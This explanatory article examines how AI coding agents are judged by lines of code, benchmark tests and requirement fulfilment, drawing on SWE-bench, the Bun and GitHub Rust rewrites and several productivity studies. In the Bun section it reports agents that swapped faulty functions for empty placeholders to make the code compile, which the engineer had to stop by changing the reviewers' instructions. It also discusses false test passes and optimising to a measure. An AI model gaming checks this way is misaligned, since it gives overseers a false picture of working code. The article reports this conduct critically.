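# Code volume, test results and requirement fulfilment as measures of AI software engineering ability

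## What are code volume, test passing and requirement fulfilment?

Code volume, test passing and requirement fulfilment are three measures of how well an AI system does the work of a software engineer. Code volume is how much code the AI writes, using measures such as lines of code, commits (saved sets of changes) or the share of a company's code that AI wrote. Test passing is whether the code gives the expected results in a set of automatic checks. Requirement fulfilment is how fully the finished software does what the people who asked for it need, including what they could reasonably expect without saying so.

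The systems measured are mostly coding agents, AI systems that read a codebase (all the source files of a program), edit files and run commands to complete a task. Counting an agent's lines of code takes seconds, and a test suite runs without human help. Checking whether software does what somebody wanted requires reading the request carefully and often talking to the person who made it. Requirement fulfilment therefore takes the most work to measure, although it is the closest of the three to what a customer pays for.

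### Requirements and specifications

A requirement is one thing the software must do, or one property it must have, for the people who asked for it. Functional requirements concern behaviour, for example that a report begins with a title. Non-functional requirements concern qualities or constraints, such as speed, security or ease of maintenance. Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, uses the word only for functional requirements. But a non-functional requirement can be just as binding, and it can constrain the code itself. Easterbrook (2004), in *What are requirements?*, a draft textbook chapter, gives the example of a customer whose only maintenance programmers know Java. That customer has good reason to insist on Java, and a program in another language would not meet the customer's needs even if it ran well.

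A specification is the statement of requirements given to whoever writes the code. It may be a bug report, a prompt, a long document or a formal description in logic. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) counts everything a coding agent receives about the task as the specification.

Specifications leave some requirements unstated. *TESTJACK* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the explicit requirements in a task's text from the implicit ones, which follow from that text together with the documented behaviour of the existing software. Implicit requirements are hard to score because two sensible readers can disagree about what a short request implies. In some cases where the text is too thin to determine what is required, Yao and colleagues therefore record a defect in the prompt and do not count the problem against the agent's code.

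### Code volume and the pull request

Most counts of code volume come from the system in which a team stores its changes. On GitHub, which hosts much of the world's open-source software, the usual unit is the pull request, a set of code changes that a developer proposes adding to the main codebase. GitHub's *About pull requests* explains that colleagues use pull requests to discuss changes, comment on particular lines and catch bugs before they reach the main codebase. This process is called code review. If the reviewers approve, someone merges the changes.

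A count of merged pull requests is slightly more informative than a count of lines, because somebody decided to accept each one. Neither count shows whether a change did what it was meant to do. Size is a poor guide to that, because a correct change can be tiny. Deng, Da and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-Bench Pro*, found that 161 of the 500 tasks in one widely used benchmark need a change of only one or two lines. An agent that writes 200 lines for such a task produces more code, but its solution is very probably worse.

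### How a SWE-bench-style task works

Evidence about test passing comes mainly from benchmarks, which are fixed collections of tasks with an agreed scoring method. Yao and colleagues cite a count of 316 new code benchmarks in 2025 and observe that nearly all coding benchmarks accept a solution if it passes a fixed set of tests. The most influential design is *SWE-bench*, which Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built from the history of real projects.

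SWE-bench began with about 93,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. The researchers kept a pull request only if the project had merged it, it resolved an issue (a ticket that reports a bug or asks for a feature) and it changed the project's test files. That left 11,407 candidates. A script split each pull request in two. Changes to files with a word like "test" in their path became the tests for the task, and everything else became the reference solution, or gold patch. The researchers ran the tests on the old code, added the reference solution and ran them again. They removed any candidate that would not install, or in which no test went from failing to passing. They also excluded tasks whose tests call functions that first appear in the reference solution, since nobody could guess those names from the issue. The final set has 2,294 tasks.

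For each task, the agent sees the issue text and the old codebase, but not the tests or the reference solution, and must submit a code change, called a patch. Each task has two groups of tests. The evaluation tests fail before the patch is applied and must pass afterwards. The regression tests pass before the patch is applied and must still pass afterwards, so they can detect a patch that fixes one thing but breaks another.

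On average, the issue text is 195 words long, the codebase has 438,000 lines and the reference solution changes 32.8 lines. The median task has 51 regression tests, but only 40 percent of tasks have two or more evaluation tests. In the other 60 percent, a single test checks whether the agent has solved the problem in the issue.

A grading program restores the old codebase, installs it, adds the tests, applies the agent's patch and runs the tests. The patch resolves the task only if every evaluation test and every regression test passes. A missing result counts as a failure, and a patch that will not apply scores zero. Agents get no partial credit, and an agent's score is the percentage of tasks it resolves. In 2023 the best model that Jimenez and colleagues tried, Claude 2, resolved 1.96 percent of the tasks.

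Later benchmarks modify this design. For SWE-bench Verified, human engineers filtered out tasks with vague issues or overly restrictive tests, according to *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026). OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that three experts reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, of which 500 were kept. The top score had reached 80.9 percent by February 2026, when OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores, partly because an audit had found faulty tests among the tasks that remained unsolved. *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026) surveys other successors, which extend the format to more programming languages, issues with images and longer pieces of work.

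SWE-bench Pro comes closest to supplying a proper specification. Besides the issue, Deng and colleagues give the agent a list of requirements in plain language and, where relevant, the names of the functions and classes that the tests use. They based the requirements on the tests and the reference solution, which makes the tasks fairer to the agent but also means that the list probably omits any need the original developers never tested.

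In the original design, moreover, the developers who fixed the problem wrote most of the tests to confirm their own fix, as Aggarwal and Hu point out. Nobody wrote the tests from the issue text. A pass therefore shows that the agent's code agrees with one past solution at the points its author thought to check. That is real evidence that the code works, and much better evidence than a line count, but it shows only indirectly whether the code meets the specification.

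### Verification and validation

Software engineers have long distinguished verification from validation, although the word "correct" can refer to either. Verification means checking whether the program matches its specification, and validation means checking whether the specification matches the need. A program can do well on either one and badly on the other.

Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson gave the distinction its standard formal treatment in their 1997 paper "Four dark corners of requirements engineering". Their earlier paper, *Deriving Specifications from Requirements*, defines a requirement as a desired relationship among things in the system's environment, and a specification as machine behaviour sufficient to bring it about. (Many engineers also use "requirement" for the individual lines of a specification.) Domain knowledge, which links the two, consists of facts about the environment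 that hold whether or not anyone builds the machine. University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, a course page based on the 1997 paper, explains that domain knowledge is in the indicative mood, for how things are, while requirements and specifications are in the optative, for how someone would like them to be.

With W for the domain knowledge, S for the specification and R for the requirement, the relation is

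W, S ⊢ R

The symbol ⊢ means "entails". If W is true of the world and the machine behaves as S prescribes, then R must follow. Code can therefore fail to meet the need either because the program doesn't satisfy S or because satisfying S doesn't achieve R.

A password system in Easterbrook's *What are Requirements?* (2004), the lecture slides that accompany the draft chapter, shows how. R is that only authorised people can get into a database. S is that the program grants access only after the user types an authorised password. W is that authorised people have passwords and never share them. If a programming mistake lets the program accept an empty password, the program violates S, and a decent test would catch the mistake. Suppose instead that the program is flawless but an employee sticks the password to a monitor. The program still passes every test and satisfies S, but R fails because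 W is false and a stranger can now read the database.

The same problem has contributed to a fatal accident. An aircraft should engage reverse thrust only when it is moving along the runway. Software cannot sense this directly, so a standard specification makes reverse thrust depend on pulses from sensors on the wheels. It relies on an assumption in W that the wheels turn exactly when the aircraft is rolling on the ground. On 14 September 1993, a Lufthansa flight touched down very lightly on a wet runway at Warsaw. According to Easterbrook's chapter, the flight computer did not detect the landing, the pilot could not engage reverse thrust, and the aircraft overshot the runway and caught fire. Two people died. The false assumption about the wheels was one of several causes.

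Easterbrook departs slightly from the usual slogan by counting the entailment as part of verification, because it is a matter of logic once W, S and R are written down. Validation then covers whether anyone has found all the important requirements and all the relevant facts about the domain, which logic cannot settle. Under either definition, checking a program against a precise specification can be objective, and a machine can do much of it. Validation remains subjective because people disagree about what is true of the world and about what they want. This largely explains why benchmark builders rely on tests.

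### A worked example: exporting orders to CSV

A hypothetical shop's order software can already export data as JSON, a structured text format for programs. The shop also wants a CSV export, a comma-separated text table that any spreadsheet can open. The specification lists six requirements. Two agents each submit a program, and hidden tests check the filter, the header row and the exact error message "No orders".

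| Requirement | Hidden test | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export only the orders that match the filter | Yes | Met | Met |
| Begin with a header row | Yes | Met | Met |
| Put quotation marks around values that contain commas | None | Not met | Met |
| Show a clear error when there are no orders | Exact words "No orders" | Met | Met, in different words |
| Leave the JSON export unchanged | None | Met | Met |
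| Export 10,000 orders in under two seconds | None | Not met | Met |
| **Lines of code** | | 420 | 110 |
| **Tests passed** | | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| **Requirements met** | | 4 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

Program A scores higher on both volume, with nearly four times as much code, and tests. Program B reports "There are no orders to export", which any user would understand, but it fails the test for the message. Under SWE-bench's all-or-nothing rule, B therefore scores zero, the same as an agent that submitted nothing. A real suite would probably add regression tests for the JSON export, but both programs would pass those, so the result would not change.

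The order reverses on requirement fulfilment, because B meets everything on the list. A writes an address such as "12 High Street, Leeds" without quotation marks, so the spreadsheet splits it across two columns and shifts the rest of that row one place to the right. A is also too slow. Giving all six requirements equal weight is crude, but no sensible weighting puts A ahead, because A meets no requirement that B misses.

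Program A is a false pass, a patch that passes the tests but violates a requirement. Program B is a false failure, a patch that meets the requirements but fails the tests. B fails because of an overspecified test, which requires a detail the specification leaves open. Yao and colleagues treat a task as well-formed when its tests check only behaviour the task requires. The CSV suite breaks that condition by requiring an exact message, and even without that requirement it would cover too little of what the shop asked for.

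These faults are specific to this test suite. The tests would rank the two programs correctly if the suite also tested for commas and speed and accepted any clear error message, but a line count can't be fixed in the same way.

The choice of measure matters more once people optimise for it, because a measure becomes less trustworthy when it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes the economist Charles Goodhart's original formulation, that a statistical pattern tends to break down once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". A company that trained or selected its agents on the CSV suite would therefore favour programs like A.

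Even B's perfect score is useful only if the list of requirements is right. Suppose the shop's bookkeeper uses a spreadsheet with German settings, in which the comma marks decimals and the semicolon separates columns. B's file opens with each order in a single cell. The program meets every requirement in its specification, but whoever wrote the specification made a wrong assumption about the bookkeeper's spreadsheet, which they could have discovered by asking the bookkeeper.

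## What does the amount of code say about an AI system's ability?

### From line counts to function points

According to legostormtroopr in *Lines-of-code considered helpful (or we should stop taking sick peoples temperatures)*, managers began counting lines of code as early as the 1950s. They wanted to know what their programmers were doing, and lines were easy to count. The count made some sense while people typed every line by hand, because a longer program usually took longer to write. But customers pay for what a program does, and a good programmer often needs fewer lines to get the same result.

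In a 1988 essay, "On the cruelty of really teaching computing science", the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra argued that if lines of code are counted, they should be counted as "lines spent", not "lines produced". Somebody has to read and maintain each line, so if two programs do the same job equally well, the shorter one is normally better.

Managers at Apple made the same mistake in early 1982, when they asked engineers on the Lisa computer project to report each week how many lines of code they had written. Bill Atkinson, who wrote the Lisa's graphics routines, had just replaced part of them with a simpler algorithm that ran almost six times faster and took about 2,000 fewer lines. His colleague Andy Hertzfeld recalls that Atkinson wrote "-2000" on the form, and that the managers soon stopped asking him to fill it in.

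In 1979, Allan Albrecht of IBM proposed an alternative called function points, which measure a program's size by what it does for its users. An analyst counts the inputs, outputs, queries and files, weights them by complexity and adds them up. A payroll system gets the same score in a wordy language as in a compact one, and the analyst can work from the specification before any code exists. This is much closer to counting requirements. However, the count requires a trained person, and the total doesn't show whether any of the functionality works.

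### AI code shares and pull request counts

Companies have revived line counting by reporting the percentage of their code that AI writes. These percentages are hard to compare because companies count different code and divide it by different totals. In October 2024 Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google, told investors that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed and accepted. In April 2025 he gave a figure of well over 30 percent, this time for checked-in code that involved people accepting AI suggestions. If an engineer accepts a suggestion and rewrites half of it, the code could count differently under the two descriptions. Days later Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, estimated that software had written perhaps 20 to 30 percent of the code in Microsoft's repositories. Those repositories include old code, so the same percentage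 would imply that AI wrote a much larger share of new code at Microsoft than at Google.

Other companies report the number of pull requests. In *GitHub Copilot Coding Agent*, a 2025 online discussion of the agent's launch, a GitHub employee reported that the company had merged almost 1,000 of the agent's pull requests in nearly three months. About 400 employees had used it, an average of roughly two and a half merged pull requests each. By November 2026 Microsoft was promoting Jaloza's *Lessons from building Copilot Cowork* (2026), an account of building one of its AI products. The promotional card advertised nine engineers and 1,211 pull requests in a day, or about 135 per engineer. If the nine had split the reviewing equally over an eight-hour day, they could have spent about three and a half minutes on each pull request.

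Microsoft has also used volume as a goal. A job advertisement for a project to replace its C and C++ code set a target of "1 engineer, 1 month, 1 million lines of code". *Migrating Legacy Like a North Star Engineer* praises the ambition but calls it dangerously naive to suggest that a few engineers with AI could modernise a codebase of several million lines in months, and warns that board members would love to believe it.

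### Why the count misleads when AI writes the code

The first problem is verbosity. An agent can pad a program with another hundred lines in seconds, whereas a person has to type them. *Twelve Ways to Be Wrong About AI-Assisted Coding* says that if a team's lines per developer rise by 40 percent after it adopts AI tools, the team has measured verbosity, not productivity. In the CSV example, the longer program met fewer of the shop's requirements.

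Duplication makes code volume a worse measure of ability. Suppose a shop's JSON export already has a 60-line function that selects orders, and the new CSV export needs the same selection. A careful programmer would call the existing function, which takes one line. An agent that copies the function adds 60 lines, and the copy counts as new work. When the shop changes its rule for selecting orders, someone must find and change both copies.

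Good work that deletes code can score very differently depending on how lines are counted, and can even score below zero. *Twelve Ways* gives the example of an engineer who replaces 2,000 lines of tangled logic with 200 clean ones. For this work, a count of lines added gives 200, a count of net change gives a loss of 1,800, and a count of lines touched gives 2,200.

Finally, the percentage depends on who is credited with each commit. Piirainen, in *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, lists a month of commits to Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. An AI account called robobun made 15,800, an automatic-fix bot made 1,600 and Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, made 790. Among these three, the AI share is 87 percent if only robobun counts as AI and 96 percent if both bots do. It is zero if each commit is credited to the person who started the tool. None of these rules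 is absurd, and a company can choose any of them.

### When a line count is informative

Willison (2026), in *Conceptual integrity and counting lines of code*, defends line count as a measure. Before agents, a software engineer produced perhaps 50 or 60 lines of production-ready code on most days, and 200 on an exceptionally good one. Willison argues that if agents let the same engineer produce a thousand debugged lines, that is a very meaningful improvement, provided the code is of the same quality, which includes being tested and maintainable. He adds that achieving this takes a huge amount of skill and experience.

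I̶t̶ ̶i̶s̶ a fair argument, and the condition carries most of it.

 

A thousand lines is 17 to 20 times the old daily output, but the amount of useful software grows as much only if the new lines are as necessary as the old ones were. Willison does not list necessity among his conditions, but he says later in the same conversation that when a feature takes one prompt and five minutes, people add features they would once have dropped, and the software loses its conceptual integrity. This term, from Fred Brooks's *The Mythical Man-Month*, means that a program's parts fit together without surprises. Willison also says that he can produce code a hundred times faster but cannot keep up with a hundred times as much.

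A line count can also describe a product without crediting anyone for its length. Willison counted 844,530 lines of Rust in the coding agent Grok Build and 950,933 in OpenAI's Codex, and concluded that such tools were much more complex than he had realised. legostormtroopr compares a team's line count to a patient's temperature, which can show that something is wrong but not what. A sudden jump in lines is a good reason to ask whether review time has risen too.

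The technology consultancy Thoughtworks is more concerned about managers rewarding code volume. Its *Coding throughput as a measure of productivity* (2026) warned in April that measuring only lines of code or pull requests often leads to large amounts of poorly aligned code. Engineers submit AI output that they have barely checked, reviewers send it back, and the process slows down. In November the consultancy extended the warning to the share of code written by AI and to tokens, the units of text by which companies meter AI use. It had seen developers generate busywork to hit such targets, an example of Goodhart's law.

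Thoughtworks gives no figures for how often this happens, but practitioners surveyed in February for *AI-Era Software Developer Productivity and Performance Metrics* (Luo and Guo, 2026) reported widespread reliance on volume measures and only moderate confidence in their current metrics. Willison is right that a large increase in good code matters, but as Thoughtworks points out, the raw count does not establish that the code is good, and people who chase the count are likely to make the code worse.

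Thoughtworks suggests the first-pass acceptance rate, or how often a team can use AI output with minimal rework, as a better indicator. Unlike a line count, this rate takes correction into account. It still depends on how carefully people review the output before accepting it, and *Twelve Ways* points out that developers under time pressure accept more suggestions, including insecure ones.

### The Bun rewrite

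Two large rewrites from 2026 come close to meeting Willison's condition, because their teams could check the code as well as count its lines. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025, and Sumner now works there. In May 2026, Sumner used a pre-release version of the company's Claude Fable 5 to translate Bun from the programming language Zig into Rust, whose compiler rejects many of the memory errors that had caused problems in Bun. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) reports that the original had 535,496 lines, excluding comments. About 64 copies of Claude worked at a time, and the translation took 11 days and cost about $165,000 at public prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year.

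The change that Sumner merged added 1,009,272 lines, and by July the Rust code ran to about 780,000. The line count therefore grew by nearly half or nearly doubled, depending on how lines are counted, though comments may account for some of the increase. The requirements stayed almost the same, because Bun was supposed to keep the same features throughout.

The timetable is an even bigger problem for line counting. Between 7 a.m. and 4 p.m. on 4 May, the first day of commits, the agents added 757,642 lines, three-quarters as many as the final change, but none of the code worked. Just after midnight on 6 May, about 16,000 compiler errors still remained. When Sumner asked for code that compiled, the agents began replacing faulty functions with empty placeholders, and he had to change the AI reviewers' instructions to stop this.

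The main evidence that the new Bun behaved like the old one came from Bun's existing tests, which could run against both versions because they are written in TypeScript. On one Linux system they made 1,386,826 checks. Sumner reports that nobody skipped or deleted a test, that he confirmed the tests were running, and that all of them passed on six platforms before he merged the code. Two further copies of Claude reviewed each change with instructions to find faults, and Sumner read much of the Rust side by side with the Zig.

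Even so, the rewrite introduced 19 known regressions, all since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in the two languages but behaves differently. In one case, a check in the Zig code also added a file to the list that Bun uses to refresh a web page during development. Rust drops that kind of check from release builds, so the version users would get no longer added the file, although the developers' debug builds still did.

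Andrew Kelley, who created Zig and had fallen out with Sumner, objects to relying on the tests at all. In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, Kelley (2026) asks why the Zig version had so many bugs if the tests were good enough to catch everything. The 19 regressions show that he has a point. But a translation only has to do what the old program did, which is a narrower requirement than being free of bugs. More than a million matching checks are strong evidence that the two programs behave the same, even if the tests missed memory leaks in the original. They are weaker evidence about mistakes introduced by the translation, which the developers of the Zig version had no reason to test for.

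Customer use provides evidence that the tests could not. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has run on the Rust version since 17 June, and Sumner writes that barely anyone noticed. The first stable release for everyone else came on 20 August (Bun, 2026), 98 days after the merge. Piirainen records several promised dates that were missed, starting with 7 July. The release also contained many new features, so the translation cannot explain the whole delay. Still, the "11 days" covers only the time to the merge, not to a finished product.

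### The GitHub rewrite

GitHub replaced the Copilot runtime, the software that manages sessions, tools and calls to AI models for its coding agent. In *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, Toub (2026) reports that the result was 800,000 lines of production Rust. But InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) gives the same number for the TypeScript code that GitHub migrated. Bun's figures show that a program's length can change a great deal in translation, so the length of the new code is a poor measure of how large the task was.

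GitHub advertised the port as the work of "just one engineer and a team of agents". Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, calls that true in a narrow sense. Stephen Toub drove the port, but teammates reviewed the work and built the parts that connect the runtime to other programming languages. Engineer's Codex (2026), in *The Codebase Rewrite is Back*, reports that the AI use cost around $120,000 and that the port took roughly three weeks of Toub's time, spread over about three and a half months. Toub estimates that a whole team would once have needed a year or two.

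Sumner had replaced everything at once, but this team moved one component per pull request and shipped 135 releases while old and new code ran together. The evidence that the new code behaved like the old therefore came from automated tests, human review and continuous use. Gradual replacement makes faults easier to trace, because only a small part of the program has changed since the last release. Human review has limits at this scale, though. InfoQ counts 128 pull requests, which works out at more than 6,000 lines each, and Jovanović notes that no human read all of the Rust.

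GitHub wanted the port to produce a runtime that programs in six languages could run inside their own processes, a goal that had little to do with the number of lines of code. In GitHub's benchmarks, running it this way was 6 to 21 times faster than using the old runtime, but in October it was still optional. Someone judging the project against its requirements would look at this in-process use first.

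### Old programs as specifications

Both teams had a working program to copy, which is an unusually detailed specification. Anyone unsure how the new version should handle a strange input can run the old one. As Engineer's Codex observes, this makes rewrites especially suitable for agents, although agents tend to miss the old system's hidden behaviour.

Other projects have used the same advantage. Willison describes a port of about 25,000 lines in which the developers of the Ladybird browser required their old and new JavaScript code to produce identical output, byte for byte. This check is stricter than an ordinary test because it compares every detail of the output, not only those a test author chose, but it still covers only the inputs that somebody tries. Chacon reports in *Grit* that agents rewrote the version-control program Git in Rust and that the result passes Git's entire test suite.

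In terms of W, S ⊢ R, a rewrite starts with most of S already settled. Users have also done much of the validation over the years by complaining when the program did not meet their needs. Problems that were never fixed carry over to the rewrite. The agents copied an off-by-one error from Bun's Zig code, and another mistake in the port let real projects trigger it. Bun is also meant to replace Node.js, an older program for running JavaScript, without changes to users' code. It passed all of its own tests in May, but in August it still passed only 82 of the 109 Node.js tests for one module.

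New software has no old version to consult, so someone must decide how it should work and, Engineer's Codex adds, whether some parts need to exist at all. The rewrites are good evidence that agents can produce hundreds of thousands of lines of code that match a detailed standard, which no count of small fixes could have shown. They are much weaker evidence that agents can work out what the standard should be.

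Willison asked Claude Code for an extension that would let a database answer queries in SPARQL, a language for querying linked data. The agent worked for more than 12 hours and produced what appeared to be a full implementation, but it was far too large to review. He wondered how valuable it could be when he had asked for it on a whim and might never take the time to understand what it did.

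## Does more AI-written code lead to more finished software?

Willison's unreviewed SPARQL extension was a single experiment and proves little about working teams. Economists have tracked the output of many thousands of developers, from the lines of code they write to the software they release.

### Evidence from 718 firms

*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) uses records from Jellyfish, a company that sells managers data about their engineering teams. The records cover about 300 million work events at 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026. They include calendar entries, code changes on GitHub, and issues in Jira, a program teams use to track their tasks.

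Chen and Stratton could not assign AI tools to firms at random, so they used a staggered difference-in-differences design. Suppose one firm starts using agents in June, and the number of issues it resolves rises from 100 a month to 110. Over the same period, a firm without agents goes from 100 to 106. The estimated effect of agents is the difference between the two increases, or 4 issues a month. The first firm would probably have resolved the other 6 anyway. The design is "staggered" because firms adopted the tools at different times, which lets late adopters serve as a comparison for early ones.

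The method works only if both groups would have followed similar paths without the tools. Chen and Stratton argue that this holds because security checks, legal approval and pilots take much longer at some firms than at others, for reasons that have little to do with growth. This is plausible, but any firms that rushed to buy the tools for a big upcoming project would still bias the result.

AI assistants, which suggest code while an engineer works, raised lines of code by 12 percent, commits by 9 percent and pull requests by 5 percent, but only the rise in commits was statistically significant. Agents raised lines of code by 30 percent, commits by 20 percent and pull requests by 23 percent, and all three increases were statistically significant.

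Chen and Stratton then measured finished work by counting resolved issues and completed epics. They count an issue as resolved once its code is running in the live product, and "epic" is Jira's name for a whole project or feature. Both counts rose slightly after firms adopted agents, but neither rise was distinguishable from zero, and they could rule out a gain of more than 12 percent.

That upper limit is about half the increase in pull requests. The data are still consistent with agents having increased finished work by 10 percent, a gain many firms would welcome.

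### From lines of code to releases

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from exactly one year earlier, when undetected use of such tools was less likely. They separated autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and autonomous agents that work on a task alone and then submit a pull request. The table gives their estimates for weeks 21 to 30 after adoption.

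| Increase in | Autocomplete | Agents working alongside | Autonomous agents | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% | 658% | about 1,630% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% | about 180% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% | about 150% |
| Projects | 14% | 26% | 14% | about 50% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | not measured | about 30% |

A release is a packaged version of a program with a version number. "Projects" here are the repositories (stores of code) a developer contributed to, so the 50 percent increase means that developers worked in more repositories, not necessarily that they completed more projects.

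Comparing the 180 percent increase in commits with the 30 percent increase in releases slightly overstates the gap, because autonomous agents add commits but cannot publish releases themselves. Without those agents, the gap is still very large, with roughly 140 percent more commits and 30 percent more releases.

The percentages also make the growth in total output look larger than it was, because Demirer and colleagues averaged each person's own change. If one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another goes from 100 to 110, the average increase is 55 percent, but their combined output grows by only 11 percent. This matters because agents working alongside developers raised commits by 217 percent in the least active quarter of developers and by 62 percent in the most active quarter.

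A release doesn't show whether anyone wants the program, so Demirer and colleagues counted new apps in four marketplaces. Apple's App Store received between 30,000 and 50,000 new apps a month from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 in April 2026. New extensions for the Chrome browser rose from around 5,000 a month in 2023 to about 13,000, and a long decline in new Android apps ended. SourceForge, an older site for desktop software, showed no acceleration.

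Use of new apps did not rise with their supply. Demirer and colleagues could measure use in three marketplaces, by ratings or downloads. In all three, the total use of each month's new apps over their first three months was flat or falling. The share of new Apple apps that attracted fewer than ten ratings in that time grew from about 79 to 86 percent. They cannot tell whether the extra apps are worse or users have no more attention to give.

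### How review limits output

Faster drafting may not produce much more software if review time limits how many pull requests a team can merge. Suppose a team drafts 20 pull requests a week, and its senior engineers set aside 12 hours a week for code review. At half an hour per pull request, they can review 24, so they review all 20 and the team merges them.

The team then adopts agents and drafts 40 pull requests a week. The reviewers can still review only 24, so drafting has risen by 100 percent but merged work by only 20 percent. The backlog grows by 16 a week and reaches 160 after ten weeks, which is almost seven weeks of reviewing. If the agents' code also takes six minutes longer to check, the reviewers can handle only 20 a week, and the team merges no more than it did before adopting agents.

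Chen and Stratton found signs of both problems. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and drew more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of code changes for revision.

Demirer and colleagues describe the same limit with a formula in which each stage of production combines the output of the stage before with human effort. If G is the output of one stage as a multiple of its old level, the output of the next stage is

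G(next) = [0.75 × G⁻³ + 0.25]^(−1/3)

The exponent comes from an estimated elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which measures how easily one input can replace another. A value below 1 means that the two inputs are mostly needed together, as code and review are. Autocomplete raised lines of code by 228 percent, so G starts at 3.28. Applying the formula five times gives 54 percent more files, 30 percent more commits, 19 percent more pull requests, 13 percent more projects and 9 percent more releases. Even with an infinite supply of code, the formula would give only about 9 percent more releases.

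The model closely matches the autocomplete column because Demirer and colleagues chose its two parameters to fit that column, and they call the model highly stylised. Its failure with agents is more informative. Agents working alongside developers raised releases by 20 percent, about double the model's ceiling. Demirer and colleagues think agents exceed its prediction because they also help with later stages, such as preparing commits and pull requests. If so, the ceiling should rise as agents take over more of the work after drafting.

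A team can also move people from drafting to reviewing. In the example, suppose a draft once took four hours and now takes two. If everybody on the team could review, and they split the same 92 hours a week between the two tasks, they could finish about 37 pull requests a week, an increase of 84 percent. Review is a bottleneck only while a team cannot or does not spend more of its time on it. Some teams will find that shift hard because reviewing unfamiliar code takes experience.

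*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. By April 2026, the average active developer was opening 44 pull requests a month, up from 21. The company's total output of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of people reviewing them grew to only 1.5 times, so the load per reviewer doubled. The company dealt with this mostly by automating review.

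The share of pull requests reviewed by a human fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39 to 21 percent. The share checked by AI reviewers rose from about 19 to about 84 percent. The company met its target, but the number of merged pull requests did not show that people were reading less of the code.

The extra code did reach the main codebase, so this is a partial counterexample to the bottleneck. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, and He and colleagues found no increase in follow-up bug fixes after AI-written changes. They read this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that such measures miss many defects and that none of their checks measures how much the added code accomplishes.

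Figures from CircleCI, which runs automated builds and tests for software teams, are more consistent with the bottleneck. According to O'Reilly, CircleCI found that teams ran 59 percent more of these builds and tests, but the median team's activity on the main branch, the version of the code from which teams usually release, fell by 7 percent. CircleCI sells a remedy for this problem, so its figures deserve some caution.

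### METR's trials

This reasoning depends on the assumption that AI speeds up drafting, but a developer could produce more lines with AI and still take just as long to finish each task. A randomised trial can test directly whether AI shortens the time a task takes, and the research organisation METR (2026) has run two.

In the first study, between February and June 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers worked on 246 tasks in projects they already knew. A random draw decided whether they could use AI on each task. Tasks took 19 percent longer when AI was allowed (confidence interval 2 to 39 percent). The study was careful and its result was surprising, but it tested the tools of early 2025 and is now mainly of historical interest.

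METR began a second experiment that August with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The 10 developers who had taken part in the first trial took an estimated 18 percent less time on tasks with AI, with an interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. The 47 new recruits took an estimated 4 percent less time, with an interval from 15 percent less to 9 percent more, so both intervals include zero.

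METR does not trust these estimates, because the people and tasks most likely to benefit from AI were often missing from the study. More developers refused to take part because they would have to do half of their tasks without AI, which one participant called "the old fashioned way". Of those who did join, 30 to 50 percent said they held back some tasks they did not want to do without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 without it. Another completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made the problem worse.

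An example shows how large this bias could be. Suppose AI cuts the time for half of a developer's tasks by 60 percent and has no effect on the rest. If all the tasks take equally long without AI, the true saving is 30 percent. If the developer withholds every task that AI speeds up, the trial will show no saving.

METR therefore thinks the real speedup is probably larger than its estimates. A reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), estimated a speedup of about 20 percent using assumptions deliberately chosen to give a high figure, and did not present it as a best guess. METR also had trouble measuring time in the trial, because developers who left an agent running often worked on something else while they waited.

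Even a perfect version of this trial would have measured only the time per task, and completing a task is just one step towards finished software. In a later survey, METR asked developers separately how much AI increased their speed and how much it increased the value of their work.

### Other explanations for the gap

The gap between code and finished software could close with time. Code written today may ship weeks or months later, and autonomous agents became widely available only in mid-2025 (Quartz, 2026), less than a year before Chen and Stratton's data end. At the company that He and colleagues studied, developers who adopted AI opened about 1.5 times as many pull requests after three months and twice as many after nine, so even the early stages of the work took time to change. Demirer told MIT Sloan, the business school where he works, that the bottlenecks reflect workflows designed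 before AI.

Delay probably explains part of the gap. Demirer and colleagues found that releases built up gradually after adoption, as we would expect from a delay. But they tracked developers for only 30 weeks, which is too short to show whether releases will catch up.

Teams might also be finishing larger features, an improvement that a count of issues would miss. Chen and Stratton tested for this by using machine learning to predict how long an engineer would need to resolve each issue. The average predicted time did not change after firms adopted AI, which is good evidence that teams were not taking on bigger tasks. It is weaker evidence about how thoroughly they did the work, since two engineers can resolve the same issue with different amounts of care.

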